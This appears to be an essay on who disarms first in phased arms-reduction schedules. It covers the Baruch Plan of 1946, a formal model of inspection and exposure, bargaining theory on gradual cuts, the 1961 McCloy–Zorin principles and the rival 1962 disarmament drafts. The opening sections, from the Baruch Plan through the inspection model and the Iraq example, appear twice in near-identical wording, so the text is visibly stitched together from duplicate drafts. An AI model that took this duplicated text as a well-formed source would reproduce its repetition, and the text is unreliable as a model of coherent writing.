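# Balanced phased reduction schedules and the question of who disarms first

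## Why rivals dispute who disarms first

A disarmament agreement has to settle the order of steps as well as the final number of weapons. Two governments that both prefer fewer weapons can still have a sequencing dispute, a disagreement over which of them must give up arms or accept inspection first. Negotiators have often tried to avoid this with a phased reduction schedule, which sets dated steps for every party so that no party has to finish its reductions before another begins.

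The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the order of nuclear disarmament in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic plant capable of serving a weapons programme. Under the terms of his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working and penalties for violators were in place. Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal. The *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would have banned atomic weapons first and given their owners three months from its entry into force to destroy them. It did not provide for inspection, and Holloway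 (2020), in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, shows from Stalin's papers that the Soviet Union added a call for permanent international control only in November. In December ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan there.

A better timetable might not have saved it. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up. Washington was also reluctant. A history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office of scientific and technical information, records that American officials saw Soviet troops in Europe as a threat while their own conventional forces were rapidly going home. They would not surrender the bomb without adequate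 controls, even though they had only about half a dozen weapons in mid-1946, according to Goldschmidt, a former director at the French Atomic Energy Commission. A dispute over who disarms first can hide an unwillingness to disarm at all, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

### Weakness partway and exposure before the cuts

Even when both governments want a deal, disputes over who disarms first usually involve two fears that need different remedies. One is the fear of being weaker partway through. A state may accept where the schedule ends but still refuse to go through a year in which its rival is stronger. The American position in 1946 rested largely on this fear, because the bomb offset Soviet ground forces, which Baruch's plan did not cover.

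The other is the fear of being inspected before the other side has cut anything. Baruch wanted the new authority to compile complete information on the world's uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks. Inspectors would have surveyed Soviet territory while the United States still had its bombs, and they might well have found Stalin's own bomb programme. Most schedules raise the same difficulty in a milder form, because cuts need a starting figure. Each party makes a baseline declaration of what it holds and where, so that others can check the cuts, but an honest declaration also gives them a list of targets.

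In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a formal theory around this second fear. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. The watcher offers better terms in their dispute as long as it sees no arming. The first state can either stay closed, leaving the watcher to rely on spies and satellites, or admit inspectors. Admitting inspectors raises the chance, $\tau$, that the watcher detects cheating. It may also raise what the watcher could win in a war or an arms race, since inspectors looking for forbidden weapons see other things too.

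Two conditions follow. Detection must be likely enough that cheating does not pay, which sets a minimum level of openness, $\underline{\tau}$. Openness must also stay low enough that the watcher would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum, $\overline{\tau}$. An inspected deal is possible only if

$$\underline{\tau} \le \overline{\tau}.$$

No inspection regime will work if the minimum access needed to be sure of compliance exceeds the maximum that the inspected state can safely grant. In the model, if inspection exposed nothing of military value, a deal would always be available, however tempting it was to cheat, because the parties could increase monitoring until cheating brought no gain. On this account, distrust blocks arms control only when the inspections needed to make trust unnecessary would expose too much of military value.

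Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office was responsible both for hiding weapons work and for protecting Saddam, at a time when the United States was backing plots to overthrow him. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces because the Admiralty feared that visitors would see how depleted its stocks were. The naval treaties of the same period did not need inspectors because a spy near a dockyard could count battleships. Coe and Vaynman also cite a 1951 CIA report that recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, while accepting that only inspections could assure Soviet compliance.

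I would not rely on the theory for exact predictions, because historians use the same diplomatic record to judge whether the trade-off in a given case was "severe" or "mild" and to learn how the talks ended.

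## Why rivals dispute who disarms first

A disarmament agreement has to settle the order of events as well as the final number of weapons. Two governments can both prefer fewer weapons and still disagree about which of them must give up arms or accept inspection first. Negotiators have often tried to avoid such sequencing disputes with a phased reduction schedule, which divides the reduction into dated steps for every party so that neither has to finish before the other begins.

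The United States and the Soviet Union disputed the order of nuclear disarmament in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities. Under the terms of his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working and penalties for violators were in place. Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It would ban atomic weapons first and give their owners three months from its entry into force to destroy them. The draft had no provision for inspection. Holloway (2020), in *The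 Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, shows from Stalin's papers that Moscow added a call for permanent international control only in November. In December ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan.

A better timetable might not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up. American officials also had a reason to keep the bomb. According to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office of scientific and technical information, they saw Soviet troops in Europe as a threat while their own conventional forces were rapidly demobilising. They would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls, even though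 the United States had only about half a dozen weapons in mid-1946, according to Goldschmidt, a former director of the French Atomic Energy Commission. A dispute over who disarms first can hide an unwillingness to disarm at all, and outsiders have difficulty telling the two apart.

### Weakness partway and exposure before the cuts

Even when governments want a deal, a dispute over the order of reductions can involve two fears that need different remedies. One is the fear of being weaker partway through. A state may accept where the schedule ends and still refuse to pass through a year in which its rival is stronger. The American position in 1946 rested largely on this fear, because the bomb offset Soviet ground forces and Baruch's plan did not limit those forces.

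The other is the fear of being inspected before the other side has cut anything. Baruch wanted the new authority to compile complete information on the world's uranium and thorium as one of its earliest tasks. Surveyors would have examined Soviet territory while the American bombs were still in their stores, and they might well have come across Stalin's own bomb programme. Later schedules raise a milder form of the same difficulty because they need a baseline declaration, in which a party states what it holds and where before the cuts begin. Others check the cuts against this declaration, but if it is honest, it can also serve as a list of targets.

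Coe and Vaynman built a formal theory around the fear of inspection in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. The watching state offers better terms on the issue in dispute as long as it sees no arming. The state that might arm can either stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or admit inspectors. Admitting inspectors raises the chance, $\tau$, that the watcher detects cheating. It may also raise what the watcher could win in a war or an arms race, since inspectors looking for forbidden weapons see other things too.

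Detection must be likely enough that cheating does not pay, which sets a minimum level of openness, $\underline{\tau}$. Openness must also stay low enough that the watcher would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum, $\overline{\tau}$. An inspected deal is possible only if

$$\underline{\tau} \le \overline{\tau}.$$

No inspection regime will work if the least access that would reassure the watcher is more than the inspected state can safely grant. The model also implies that if inspection exposed nothing of military value, a deal would always be available, however tempting it was to cheat, because the parties could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. In this model, distrust blocks arms control only when the access that would make trust unnecessary exposes too much.

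Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible both for hiding weapons work and for protecting Saddam's life, at a time when the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection because the Admiralty feared that visitors would see how far its war stocks had run down. The naval treaties of the same period did without inspectors because spies and newspapers could count battleships. Coe and Vaynman also cite a 1951 CIA report that recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, while accepting that only inspections could assure Soviet compliance.

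The theory explains these episodes better than it could have predicted them, because scholars judge whether the trade-off was "severe" or "mild" from much the same diplomatic record that shows how the talks ended. Governments also changed their minds about how severe it was. In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators backed away from their own demand for inspections anywhere at any time once they considered having Soviet inspectors in American factories.

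Rivals sometimes disagree over a single number. Early in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. Daley presents this as a warning for agreements to monitor the computing used to train AI models, and later sections also discuss the question of who goes first in relation to AI.

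Coe and Vaynman note in passing that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a cap of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when the rival has none. A phased schedule can therefore begin with light checks while arsenals are large and add intrusive ones as they shrink. Each side then opens up roughly as the other disarms, but the hardest inspections come at the end.

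### What counts as a balanced cut

The fear of being weaker partway is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose side A holds 100 weapons and side B holds 60.

| Rule | A | B | Ratio of A to B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 1.67 | 40 |
| Each side cuts 20 | 80 | 40 | 2.00 | 40 |
| Each side halves | 50 | 30 | 1.67 | 20 |
| Common ceiling of 40, after step 1 | 85 | 55 | 1.55 | 30 |
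| after step 2 | 70 | 50 | 1.40 | 20 |
| after step 3 | 55 | 45 | 1.22 | 10 |
| after step 4 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0 |

Cutting the same number from each side favours the side with more, though it sounds fair. A's lead stays at 40 weapons, but the ratio widens from 1.67 to 2, and two further rounds would leave A with 40 weapons and B with none. Halving both arsenals is an equal-percentage cut, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The last four rows lead to an equal ceiling, so the side with more must cut more, with A destroying 60 weapons and B only 20.

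"Balanced" can therefore mean keeping the ratio or reaching equality. A will prefer to keep the ratio, because it paid for its lead and may need it to offset weakness in some other kind of force. B will object that a treaty preserving A's lead would leave B inferior, only at lower cost. The balance principle, the rule that no state may gain military advantage at any stage of disarmament, does not settle the dispute, since A can complain that every step towards a common ceiling improves B's relative position.

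The same government can favor different formulas at different times. In March 1928 the Soviet Union proposed that the largest armies shrink by half, a middle group by a third and smaller ones by a quarter. If A starts at 100 in the top group and B at 60 in the middle one, they end at 50 and 40. In September 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council each cut their forces by one-third within a year. That would take A and B to about 67 and 40, which preserves their original ratio.

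Patience does not make it easier for rivals to agree on who disarms first. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon models cooperation as a bargain over terms followed by a long period of enforcement. States that care a lot about the future find a deal easier to enforce, but they also have reason to bargain harder and hold out longer.

Agreement on the final number does not settle the order of the cuts. If A and B agree on 40 each and A makes all its cuts first, A has 40 weapons against B's 60 until B cuts. If B goes first, it has 40 against A's 100, a ratio of 2.5. Four matched steps reduce the danger. If B makes its first cut and A fails to follow, B has 55 against 100, a ratio of 1.82, which is worse than where B started but much better than 2.5. Treaties set such stages with interim ceilings, which are limits that each party must meet by a set date before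 the final level is reached. Many also add a transition condition, which specifies what the parties must do and verify before the next stage may begin.

### Why small steps help, and where they stop helping

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic case for dividing a bargain in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, two parties each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives the same. Whoever is due to pay second can keep its money after the first has paid, and since both foresee this, neither pays. If they split each million into a hundred payments of $10,000, neither ever has more than one payment at risk, and a party that cheats on the fifth loses the other's remaining ninety-five. Early instalments also let each side show that it understands what the arrangement is worth. Schelling suggested that rivals might negotiate minor items for practice before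 a large one.

The general condition is short. A party complies at step $k$ if

$$g_k \le \delta V_{k+1},$$

where $g_k$ is what it gains by cheating at that step, $V_{k+1}$ is the value of the cooperation still to come, and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. Take a reduction worth 10 units to each side, in which a side that keeps its weapons while the other disarms gains an extra 6. Done in one step, there is no later cooperation to lose, and cheating pays. Done in ten steps, the gain from cheating at any one of them is 0.6. With $\delta$ at 0.9, the nine steps that follow the first are worth about 5.5 at that moment, so both sides comply.

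No step follows the tenth, so cheating there again gains 0.6 and loses nothing. Both sides can see this from the start. If each expects the other to cheat at step ten, neither has future cooperation to protect at step nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. A schedule therefore needs something of value beyond its last date, such as continuing relations that both sides want to keep or a benefit that arrives only on completion.

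In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives, in which one side acts without waiting for an agreement. It announces a small concession, carries it out on the announced date, and invites the rival to respond in kind, with larger concessions to follow if the rival does. It keeps enough force throughout to defend itself. Osgood's scheme settles who goes first by making the first concession small enough that the side making it can accept getting nothing in return, but it cannot force the rival to respond.

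An important difference between destroying weapons and paying instalments is that a party that feels cheated cannot quickly rebuild what it has destroyed. Lockwood and Thomas (2002) model this kind of irreversibility in *Gradualism and Irreversibility* and name disarmament as one application. In their model, two players choose a level of cooperation in every period and can never lower it. This helps by preventing either player from reversing past cuts, but it also removes the usual punishment, which is to reverse one's own. A wronged player can only refuse to make the next cut. Complete disarmament in a single move therefore cannot be sustained, because no further cuts would remain to withhold.

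In their worked example, each player gains one unit for every unit of the other's cooperation and loses half the square of its own. Full cooperation, the best level for both together, is 1. With $\delta$ at 0.8, the best sustainable path starts at 0.4, and the equation then gives 0.5, 0.556 and 0.593, approaching 0.8 without passing it. The first cut is the largest, and the later ones shrink. Near full cooperation, another joint step brings almost no gain, but a player that skips its share still avoids a noticeable loss. At 0.9, for instance, a further joint step of 0.01 would bring each player about 0.001 per period, while skipping it would avoid a loss of about 0.009. More patient players get closer to 1, but they stop short of it for any $\delta$ below 1.

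Lockwood and Thomas also treat a simpler case, in which costs and benefits rise in straight lines up to the full level of cooperation. If each unit of cooperation is worth twice as much to the other player as it costs the one who provides it, cooperation can rise all the way towards the full level when $\delta$ is above one-half. When $\delta$ is one-half or below, neither player ever makes a cut. Dividing the reduction into smaller steps does not help unless the steps also come closer together in time, because players discount the next step less when the wait is short.

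These results apply only partly to weapons. The players see each other's every move, whereas governments need inspections to see what their rivals do. Costs in the worked example also change smoothly, but equal cuts in weapons can create very unequal temptations to cheat. A state that secretly keeps its last ten bombs after its rival has destroyed all of its own may gain far more than it would by hiding ten out of a thousand.

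The model's result on who moves first is encouraging, though. Lockwood and Thomas found that, as players become very patient, they can gain almost as much by taking turns as by moving simultaneously.

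## The 1961 McCloy–Zorin principles and the draft treaties of 1962

For years after the Baruch Plan failed, the Soviet Union kept demanding a nuclear ban first, regardless of any cuts to conventional forces. It dropped the demand on 30 September 1954, when Andrei Vyshinsky told the UN General Assembly that his government would negotiate on the basis of an Anglo-French plan from that June, which alternated nuclear and conventional disarmament in stages. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study written under contract for the American disarmament agency, covers the negotiations that followed.

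By March 1955 both sides wanted to begin with a freeze on military forces and spending, and then to cut troops and conventional arms in two stages. They disagreed over whether nuclear production should stop at the end of the first stage, as the Western governments proposed, or at the start of the second, as the Soviet Union proposed. These points were close in time, but under the Western plan the second stage could begin only after an international control organ had reported on the first. The Soviet Union, whose stockpile was smaller than the American one, would therefore have stopped production before it knew whether the second stage would happen. Under the Soviet plan, production would have stopped as nuclear disarmament began.

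The two sides disagreed more over the weapons themselves. The Western plan would eliminate them only after both rounds of conventional cuts, while the Soviet plan would do so at the start of the second round. On 19 April Britain and France proposed a point between the two. The United States and Canada withheld approval until they had heard the Soviet reply.

Two other disagreements continued after these plans. The Western side wanted troop ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 for Britain and France. As in 1948, the Soviet Union wanted all five countries to cut their troops by a third. The two sides also disagreed about how to move from one stage to the next. The Western side would wait for the control organ's report and treat deadlines as tentative, which Soviet writers called a residue of the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union wanted each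 stage to follow the last on a fixed schedule of six to twelve months.

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted the Western troop levels, the Western timing for nuclear disarmament and the Western idea of a single control organ. It also conceded that a government could hide nuclear weapons from inspectors. Jules Moch, the French delegate, remarked that "the whole thing looks too good to be true". The offer had catches, including the closure of all overseas bases within two years and a timetable of one year per stage, and the two sides still disagreed on inspection. The United States did not pursue it. On 6 September its delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position that Washington had taken before that summer's Geneva summit, including the order of steps that the Soviet Union had largely accepted.

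### The joint statement of September 1961

In September 1959 Nikita Khrushchev proposed general and complete disarmament within four years, under which states would keep only police forces. His plan left nuclear weapons to the third and last stage. In June 1960 the Soviet Union moved nuclear delivery vehicles, meaning the missiles, aircraft, ships and guns that carry warheads, to the first stage, where France had suggested starting. In exchange, it wanted foreign bases closed in the first stage too. The ten-nation talks on these plans collapsed the same month when the Communist delegations walked out.

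The United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on principles before reopening negotiations. President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, met the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin in Washington, Moscow and New York between June and September 1961. McCloy had worked on disarmament before. According to the Soviet *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he told Khrushchev that he had been a member of the "Baruch Committee". During the same months East Germany built the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing.

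The result was the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961), dated 20 September. It is cited here under the names of the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations because they signed the covering letter. The fourth, fifth and sixth of its eight principles concern the order of disarmament.

Paragraph 4 sets a timetable for disarmament and conditions for moving from one stage to the next. States would disarm in an agreed sequence, completing each measure and each stage within a specified time. The next stage could begin only after a review of the last one and a decision that the parties had carried out all its measures and that inspectors had verified them. Any extra inspection arrangements for the coming stage also had to be, "when appropriate, ready to operate". The United States conceded time limits for every stage, and the Soviet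 Union abandoned its insistence on automatic transition.

The earlier drafts show what worried the negotiators. In the opening American text, which survives in the State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, the next stage could begin only once the parties had agreed on the inspection arrangements it required. The word "agreed" was still in the American draft of early September but not in the final version. If it had stayed, either side could have halted the process between stages by declining to agree on the next round of inspections. The final wording requires a decision but does not specify who makes it or what happens if the time limit passes without one.

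In the session of 30 June, Zorin pressed the Americans on why they would set time limits for individual measures but not add them up into a limit for the whole programme, according to the State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*. McCloy did not want a single treaty on total disarmament to hold up smaller measures that the parties could agree on sooner. Paragraph 8 of the joint statement allows early measures as long as they do not prejudice the full programme and can form part of it.

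Paragraph 5 is the balance principle, under which no state or group of states may "gain military advantage" at any stage. In the American draft of June, the test had been whether disarmament would "adversely affect the security of any State". That test compared each state with its own previous position, and almost any general would say that losing weapons fails it. The final wording compares states with each other, which requires a common measure of strength that the eight principles do not contain. Negotiators were left to argue over how many tanks offset a bomber, or how many missiles an air base in Turkey is worth.

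Within weeks of the agreement, the two sides were disputing what balance required. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961) records the debate of 15 November, in which Zorin used the balance principle to attack the disarmament programme that Kennedy had presented in September. He said the American first stage would reduce delivery vehicles, in which the Soviet Union was ahead, and leave untouched the foreign bases, which only the United States had. He was wrong about who was ahead, since the Americans had far more long-range bombers and missiles. His complaint about the bases was harder to dismiss, because a reduction that looks even within one kind of weapon may still shift the balance if the rival relies on something the reduction doesn't cover.

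### The clause on what each side kept

Paragraph 6 calls for strict international control "from beginning to end" and for an International Disarmament Organization whose inspectors would have unrestricted access, without veto, to all places as necessary for effective verification. It also says that the extent of control at each stage would depend on what was needed to verify that stage's disarmament measures. This weakened the apparent Soviet concession on inspection, because a government could read it as allowing control only over the weapons it had promised to destroy.

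A clause in the American draft required inspectors to ensure not only that reductions took place "but also that retained armed forces and armaments do not exceed agreed levels". Zorin accepted everything in the American text except this clause. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, sent in mid-September, McCloy and Arthur Dean, the other senior American in the talks, recommended giving it up. They argued that a refusal over one sentence, after the Soviet Union had accepted everything else, would look like a pretext for avoiding agreement. Signing would also end what they called the Soviet monopoly on general and complete disarmament. They proposed to protect the American position by restating it in a memorandum filed with the UN, in the forthcoming American disarmament plan, in speeches, and in a letter to Zorin.

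McCloy and Zorin exchanged letters on 20 September, the day of the joint statement. McCloy wrote that control over retained forces was "a key element in the United States position" and that omitting the clause did not change that position. Zorin replied that the Soviet Union would accept control over disarmament but not over armaments. The two governments published this disagreement along with the joint statement.

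The clause mattered because inspectors who attend only the destruction of weapons cannot tell how many remain. Suppose a state declares 100 missiles and promises to destroy 30. The inspectors can certify that 30 are gone. If the state really had 150, it now has 120. If it had 100 but built another 40 during the year, it has 110. The certificate is accurate in both cases, but the state has more than the 70 missiles it is supposed to have. Inspectors can catch a false declaration only by checking the initial count, and new production only by watching factories. Clemens and Griffiths report that at the 1960 talks the Soviet Union had refused to let anyone verify the initial figures.

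Khrushchev had explained his position on inspection to McCloy in person on 27 July 1961. *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (Usachev and Sukhodrev, 1961) records that he spent the first part of the meeting threatening war over Berlin, then turned to inspection. If monitoring covered every country before disarmament began, he said, it "would be nothing other than intelligence". The Americans would see what the Soviet Union had, revise their estimates, and perhaps lose interest in disarming. He wanted monitoring at each stage to be limited to that stage's measures, so that inspectors could not see weapons due for destruction later. Once disarmament was complete, they could go anywhere, because there would be no military secrets left.

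Khrushchev told McCloy that no inspector would get near the Soviet missiles while the United States kept bases abroad. The Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles in 1961, and Khrushchev had spent years implying that it had more. Early inspections would have shown American planners how few there were and where to aim. Coe and Vaynman later modelled this fear of exposure.

Adlai Stevenson replied for the United States in the November debate that there was no point in verifying that a state had destroyed one weapon without a guarantee that it was not producing two others. The danger, he argued, lay in the weapons that remained, however many the parties destroyed. He said that under the Soviet concept arsenals might be larger at the end of the first stage than at the start, because states would "disarm in public" while remaining free to rearm secretly.

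Neither argument refutes the other. Zorin pointed out in the same debate that Khrushchev had offered to accept any Western proposals on control if the West first accepted the Soviet disarmament programme. The Western governments wanted to work out the controls together with the cuts, and under this offer they too would have had to commit themselves before knowing the terms.

### Two orders of disarmament

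The two governments brought full plans to a new conference of eighteen nations in Geneva in the spring of 1962. The Soviet draft treaty of March is among the papers attached to *Communication dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (Zorin and Dean, 1962). The American plan of 18 April, an outline of provisions rather than a finished treaty, was published as *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1962). Both plans repeat the balance principle and the transition condition almost word for word, but they put the steps in very different orders.

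| | American Outline | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two stages of three years, then a third of agreed length | Four years in all, with a first stage of 15 months |
| Nuclear delivery vehicles | 70 percent left after Stage I, 35 after Stage II, none after Stage III | None left after Stage I |
| Nuclear weapons | No new fissile material for weapons from Stage I; no weapons left after Stage III | None left after Stage II |
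| Foreign bases | Reductions begin in Stage II | None left after Stage I |
| American and Soviet troops, each | 2.1 million after Stage I, then half that after Stage II | 1.7 million after Stage I, 1 million after Stage II |
| Checks on arms not yet due for destruction | Gradual, by zones | None until disarmament is complete |

The American schedule was more intricate than the Soviet one. It listed ten categories of major weapons, from heavy bombers and long-range missiles down to tanks, artillery and warships. Each party would declare its inventory on an agreed date and cut each type within each category by 30 percent. The United States, for instance, would count its B-52 bombers, Atlas missiles and Polaris missiles separately. Counting by type would have prevented a government from meeting its quota by scrapping only its oldest equipment.

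The parties would make the 30 percent cut in three one-year steps, taking a stock of 100 to 90, 80 and then 70. In the first part of each year they would move that year's share into depots under international supervision, and in the second part they would destroy it or convert it to peaceful use. Before destroying its own weapons, each side could thus see that the other had handed over that year's share. Stage II would eliminate half of what remained, leaving 35, and Stage III would eliminate the rest.

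New production could have undone such a schedule, so the American draft required a party to scrap an extra old weapon for each new one it built in the same category during Stage I. Production also had to stay within an agreed allowance. A party that started with 100 tanks and built five in the first year would have to scrap 15 to reach 90. For larger aircraft and for missiles with a range of at least 300 kilometres, the rule applied to destructive power as well as to numbers. If a new missile could do twice the damage of an old one, the party would have to give up two old ones for it.

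The United States proposed cutting weapons by equal percentages, which would have preserved its proportional lead in long-range missiles until the last stage. For troops, of which the Soviet Union had more, it proposed an equal ceiling. The percentage rule would also have preserved the Soviet lead in tanks, but the formulas favored the United States on missiles and troops, the two measures that worried American planners most.

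*Letter from Gilpatric to McCloy, August 10* shows that this was deliberate. In it, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave the Defense Department's terms for an earlier version of the plan in 1961. He would accept 2.1 million troops on each side, provided that "equitable" and "proportionate" steps meant small American reductions and large Soviet ones. He also wanted delivery vehicles to be cut only alongside conventional forces, because the United States needed to keep a nuclear "equalizer" against the larger Soviet and Chinese armies.

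Gilpatric argued for the link on the grounds that destroying bombers and missiles was for practical purposes permanent, whereas a government could quickly call up soldiers it had sent home. Even if nuclear and troop cuts went at the same pace on paper, the United States would be making the more lasting sacrifice, and if the nuclear cuts ran ahead, it would also be exposed. He wrote that general language about balance was not enough to secure the American right to the equalizer, but six weeks later that language became paragraph 5. In *Memorandum from McCloy to President Kennedy, August 11*, McCloy (1961) listed the link as the one point still in dispute inside the government. The Outline of 1962 met most of the Pentagon's concern by reducing missiles, tanks and troops in the same three yearly steps.

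The first stage of the Soviet draft would have eliminated the nuclear delivery systems that offset imbalances in conventional forces. Within 15 months, the parties would destroy every rocket, aircraft, surface warship and gun capable of delivering a nuclear weapon, together with all submarines. They would also dismantle foreign bases and bring home troops stationed abroad. From the first day of the stage, military aircraft able to carry weapons of mass destruction could not fly beyond their own country's borders, and warships could not leave territorial waters.

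These rules applied to everyone, and each superpower would end the first stage with 1.7 million troops, but geography made the effects unequal. American soldiers would be across an ocean from the allies they were meant to protect, without bases to return to, while Soviet soldiers would be near the Polish border. Clemens and Griffiths conclude that eliminating delivery vehicles and overseas bases together would have ended the main American and British means of deterrence, which made this part of the plan "absolutely unacceptable" to both countries.

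The Soviet order had a technical argument. Khrushchev had told McCloy that nuclear bombs are easy to hide, but that keeping them would make no sense if the parties destroyed every missile, aircraft and submarine that could carry them. Launchers are larger than warheads and easier to find, so it is reasonable to begin with them. The argument is weaker without checks on retained weapons, because a state that hid a few missiles along with its bombs would have the only working nuclear force in the world.

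The American order had its own weak point at the start of Stage II, which required both the completion of Stage I and the accession of all "militarily significant" states to the treaty. Those states must have included China, which was not at the conference. The Soviet Union could have carried out every cut in the first three years and then seen the process suspended because a third country refused to join, with American bases still in place and 70 percent of American delivery vehicles intact. Under the Soviet draft, the new disarmament organization would decide whether to proceed by a two-thirds vote among Communist, Western and neutral members. If each group held a third of the votes, either bloc would need only one neutral vote to block the move. Clemens and Griffiths note that the Soviet drafters never explained how this decision could be reconciled with a fixed four-year timetable.

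The Soviet Union made several concessions over the summer. In July it accepted the American proportions for cutting conventional arms, 30 percent in the first stage and 35 percent of the original stock in each of the next two. However, it applied them to all arms, including light ones that inspectors could hardly count, whereas the Americans had limited Stage I to major weapons. Andrei Gromyko, by then foreign minister, offered a schedule of five years instead of four and suggested a limit of 1.9 million troops, halfway between the two proposals.

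He made his largest concession at the General Assembly on 21 September 1962, when he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep "an agreed, strictly limited number" of intercontinental missiles until the end of Stage II, along with anti-missile and anti-aircraft missiles. American scientists had urged such a "nuclear umbrella" two years earlier in Moscow at a Pugwash meeting, an unofficial conference of scientists. The proposal addressed the fear of weakness partway through disarmament. Each superpower would still have some nuclear force against the other's army, and a state that had hidden a few missiles would no longer hold the only ones. The missiles had to be on each country's own territory, which would have excluded submarines at sea and bombers based abroad. The concession narrowed the dispute over the order of disarmament, but when Western diplomats asked about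 numbers and other details that winter, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin told them to accept the principle first.

### Opening a country zone by zone

The most inventive part of the American Outline was an attempt to check retained weapons without revealing all of them at once. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency offered it as an example of how inspection could grow with the amount of disarmament and with the risk that cheating posed. It would have worked like this:

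1. Each party divides its territory into an agreed number of zones. Any of them may come up for inspection from the start of Stage I.
2. At the beginning of each step, the party declares how many weapons and troops it has in every zone, and what restricted activities go on there. It does not say exactly where they are.
3. The other side chooses which zones to inspect, up to the number allowed by the schedule.
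4. The inspected party then reveals the exact locations of everything in the chosen zones.
5. Inspectors search those zones from the air and on the ground, with free access for whatever they need to verify. Special arrangements guard against anyone moving weapons in or out during the search.
6. An inspected zone stays open to further inspection while the search extends to new ones. By the end of Stage III the whole country is open.

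The method is a form of sampling. A government that wants to hide missiles does not know which zone its rival will pick, so it risks exposure everywhere even while most of its territory remains closed. Suppose a country has 20 zones, the inspectors choose at random, and they always find what is hidden in a zone they search. If illegal weapons are in $h$ zones and inspectors open $k$, the chance of finding at least some of them is

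$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{20-h}{k}}{\binom{20}{k}}.$$

| Zones opened | Weapons hidden in 1 zone | In 2 zones | In 5 zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 19% | 45% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 52% | 87% |
| 13 of 20 | 65% | 89% | over 99% |

Opening six zones, about 30 percent of the country, would probably expose a large programme spread over several regions, but a small store in one place would more likely than not go undetected. That is tolerable early on because a hidden store matters less while the arsenals are large, and the chance of detection rises as they shrink.

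Zonal inspection was a serious but incomplete answer to Khrushchev's objection. Clemens and Griffiths report that the Soviet Union rejected it as "inspection prior to disarmament", and therefore as espionage. Some exposure would indeed have come before disarmament. The opening declarations would have shown the Americans how many missiles were in each region, and because the Soviet Union had very few launch sites, inspecting one well-chosen zone could have revealed a large share of its force. Missiles on fixed pads cannot be moved once a rival has located them. If the process had broken down after Stage I, the Soviet Union could have closed its borders again, but the Americans would still have known where those missiles were. The United States had less to lose because so much about its forces was already public.

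### Propaganda, and what outlasted it

The political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee argued that both superpowers' disarmament plans were propaganda. Plenty of evidence supports this view of the Soviet plans. Clemens and Griffiths, to whose study Nogee contributed, think that Moscow neither expected nor sought serious negotiations on its comprehensive proposals of 1957 to 1962, and that the real bargaining was over smaller measures such as a test ban. Khrushchev also told McCloy in July 1961 that disarmament could begin with missiles or with ground weapons, whichever the Americans preferred. He would probably have been less flexible if his government had worked out which sequence it could survive.

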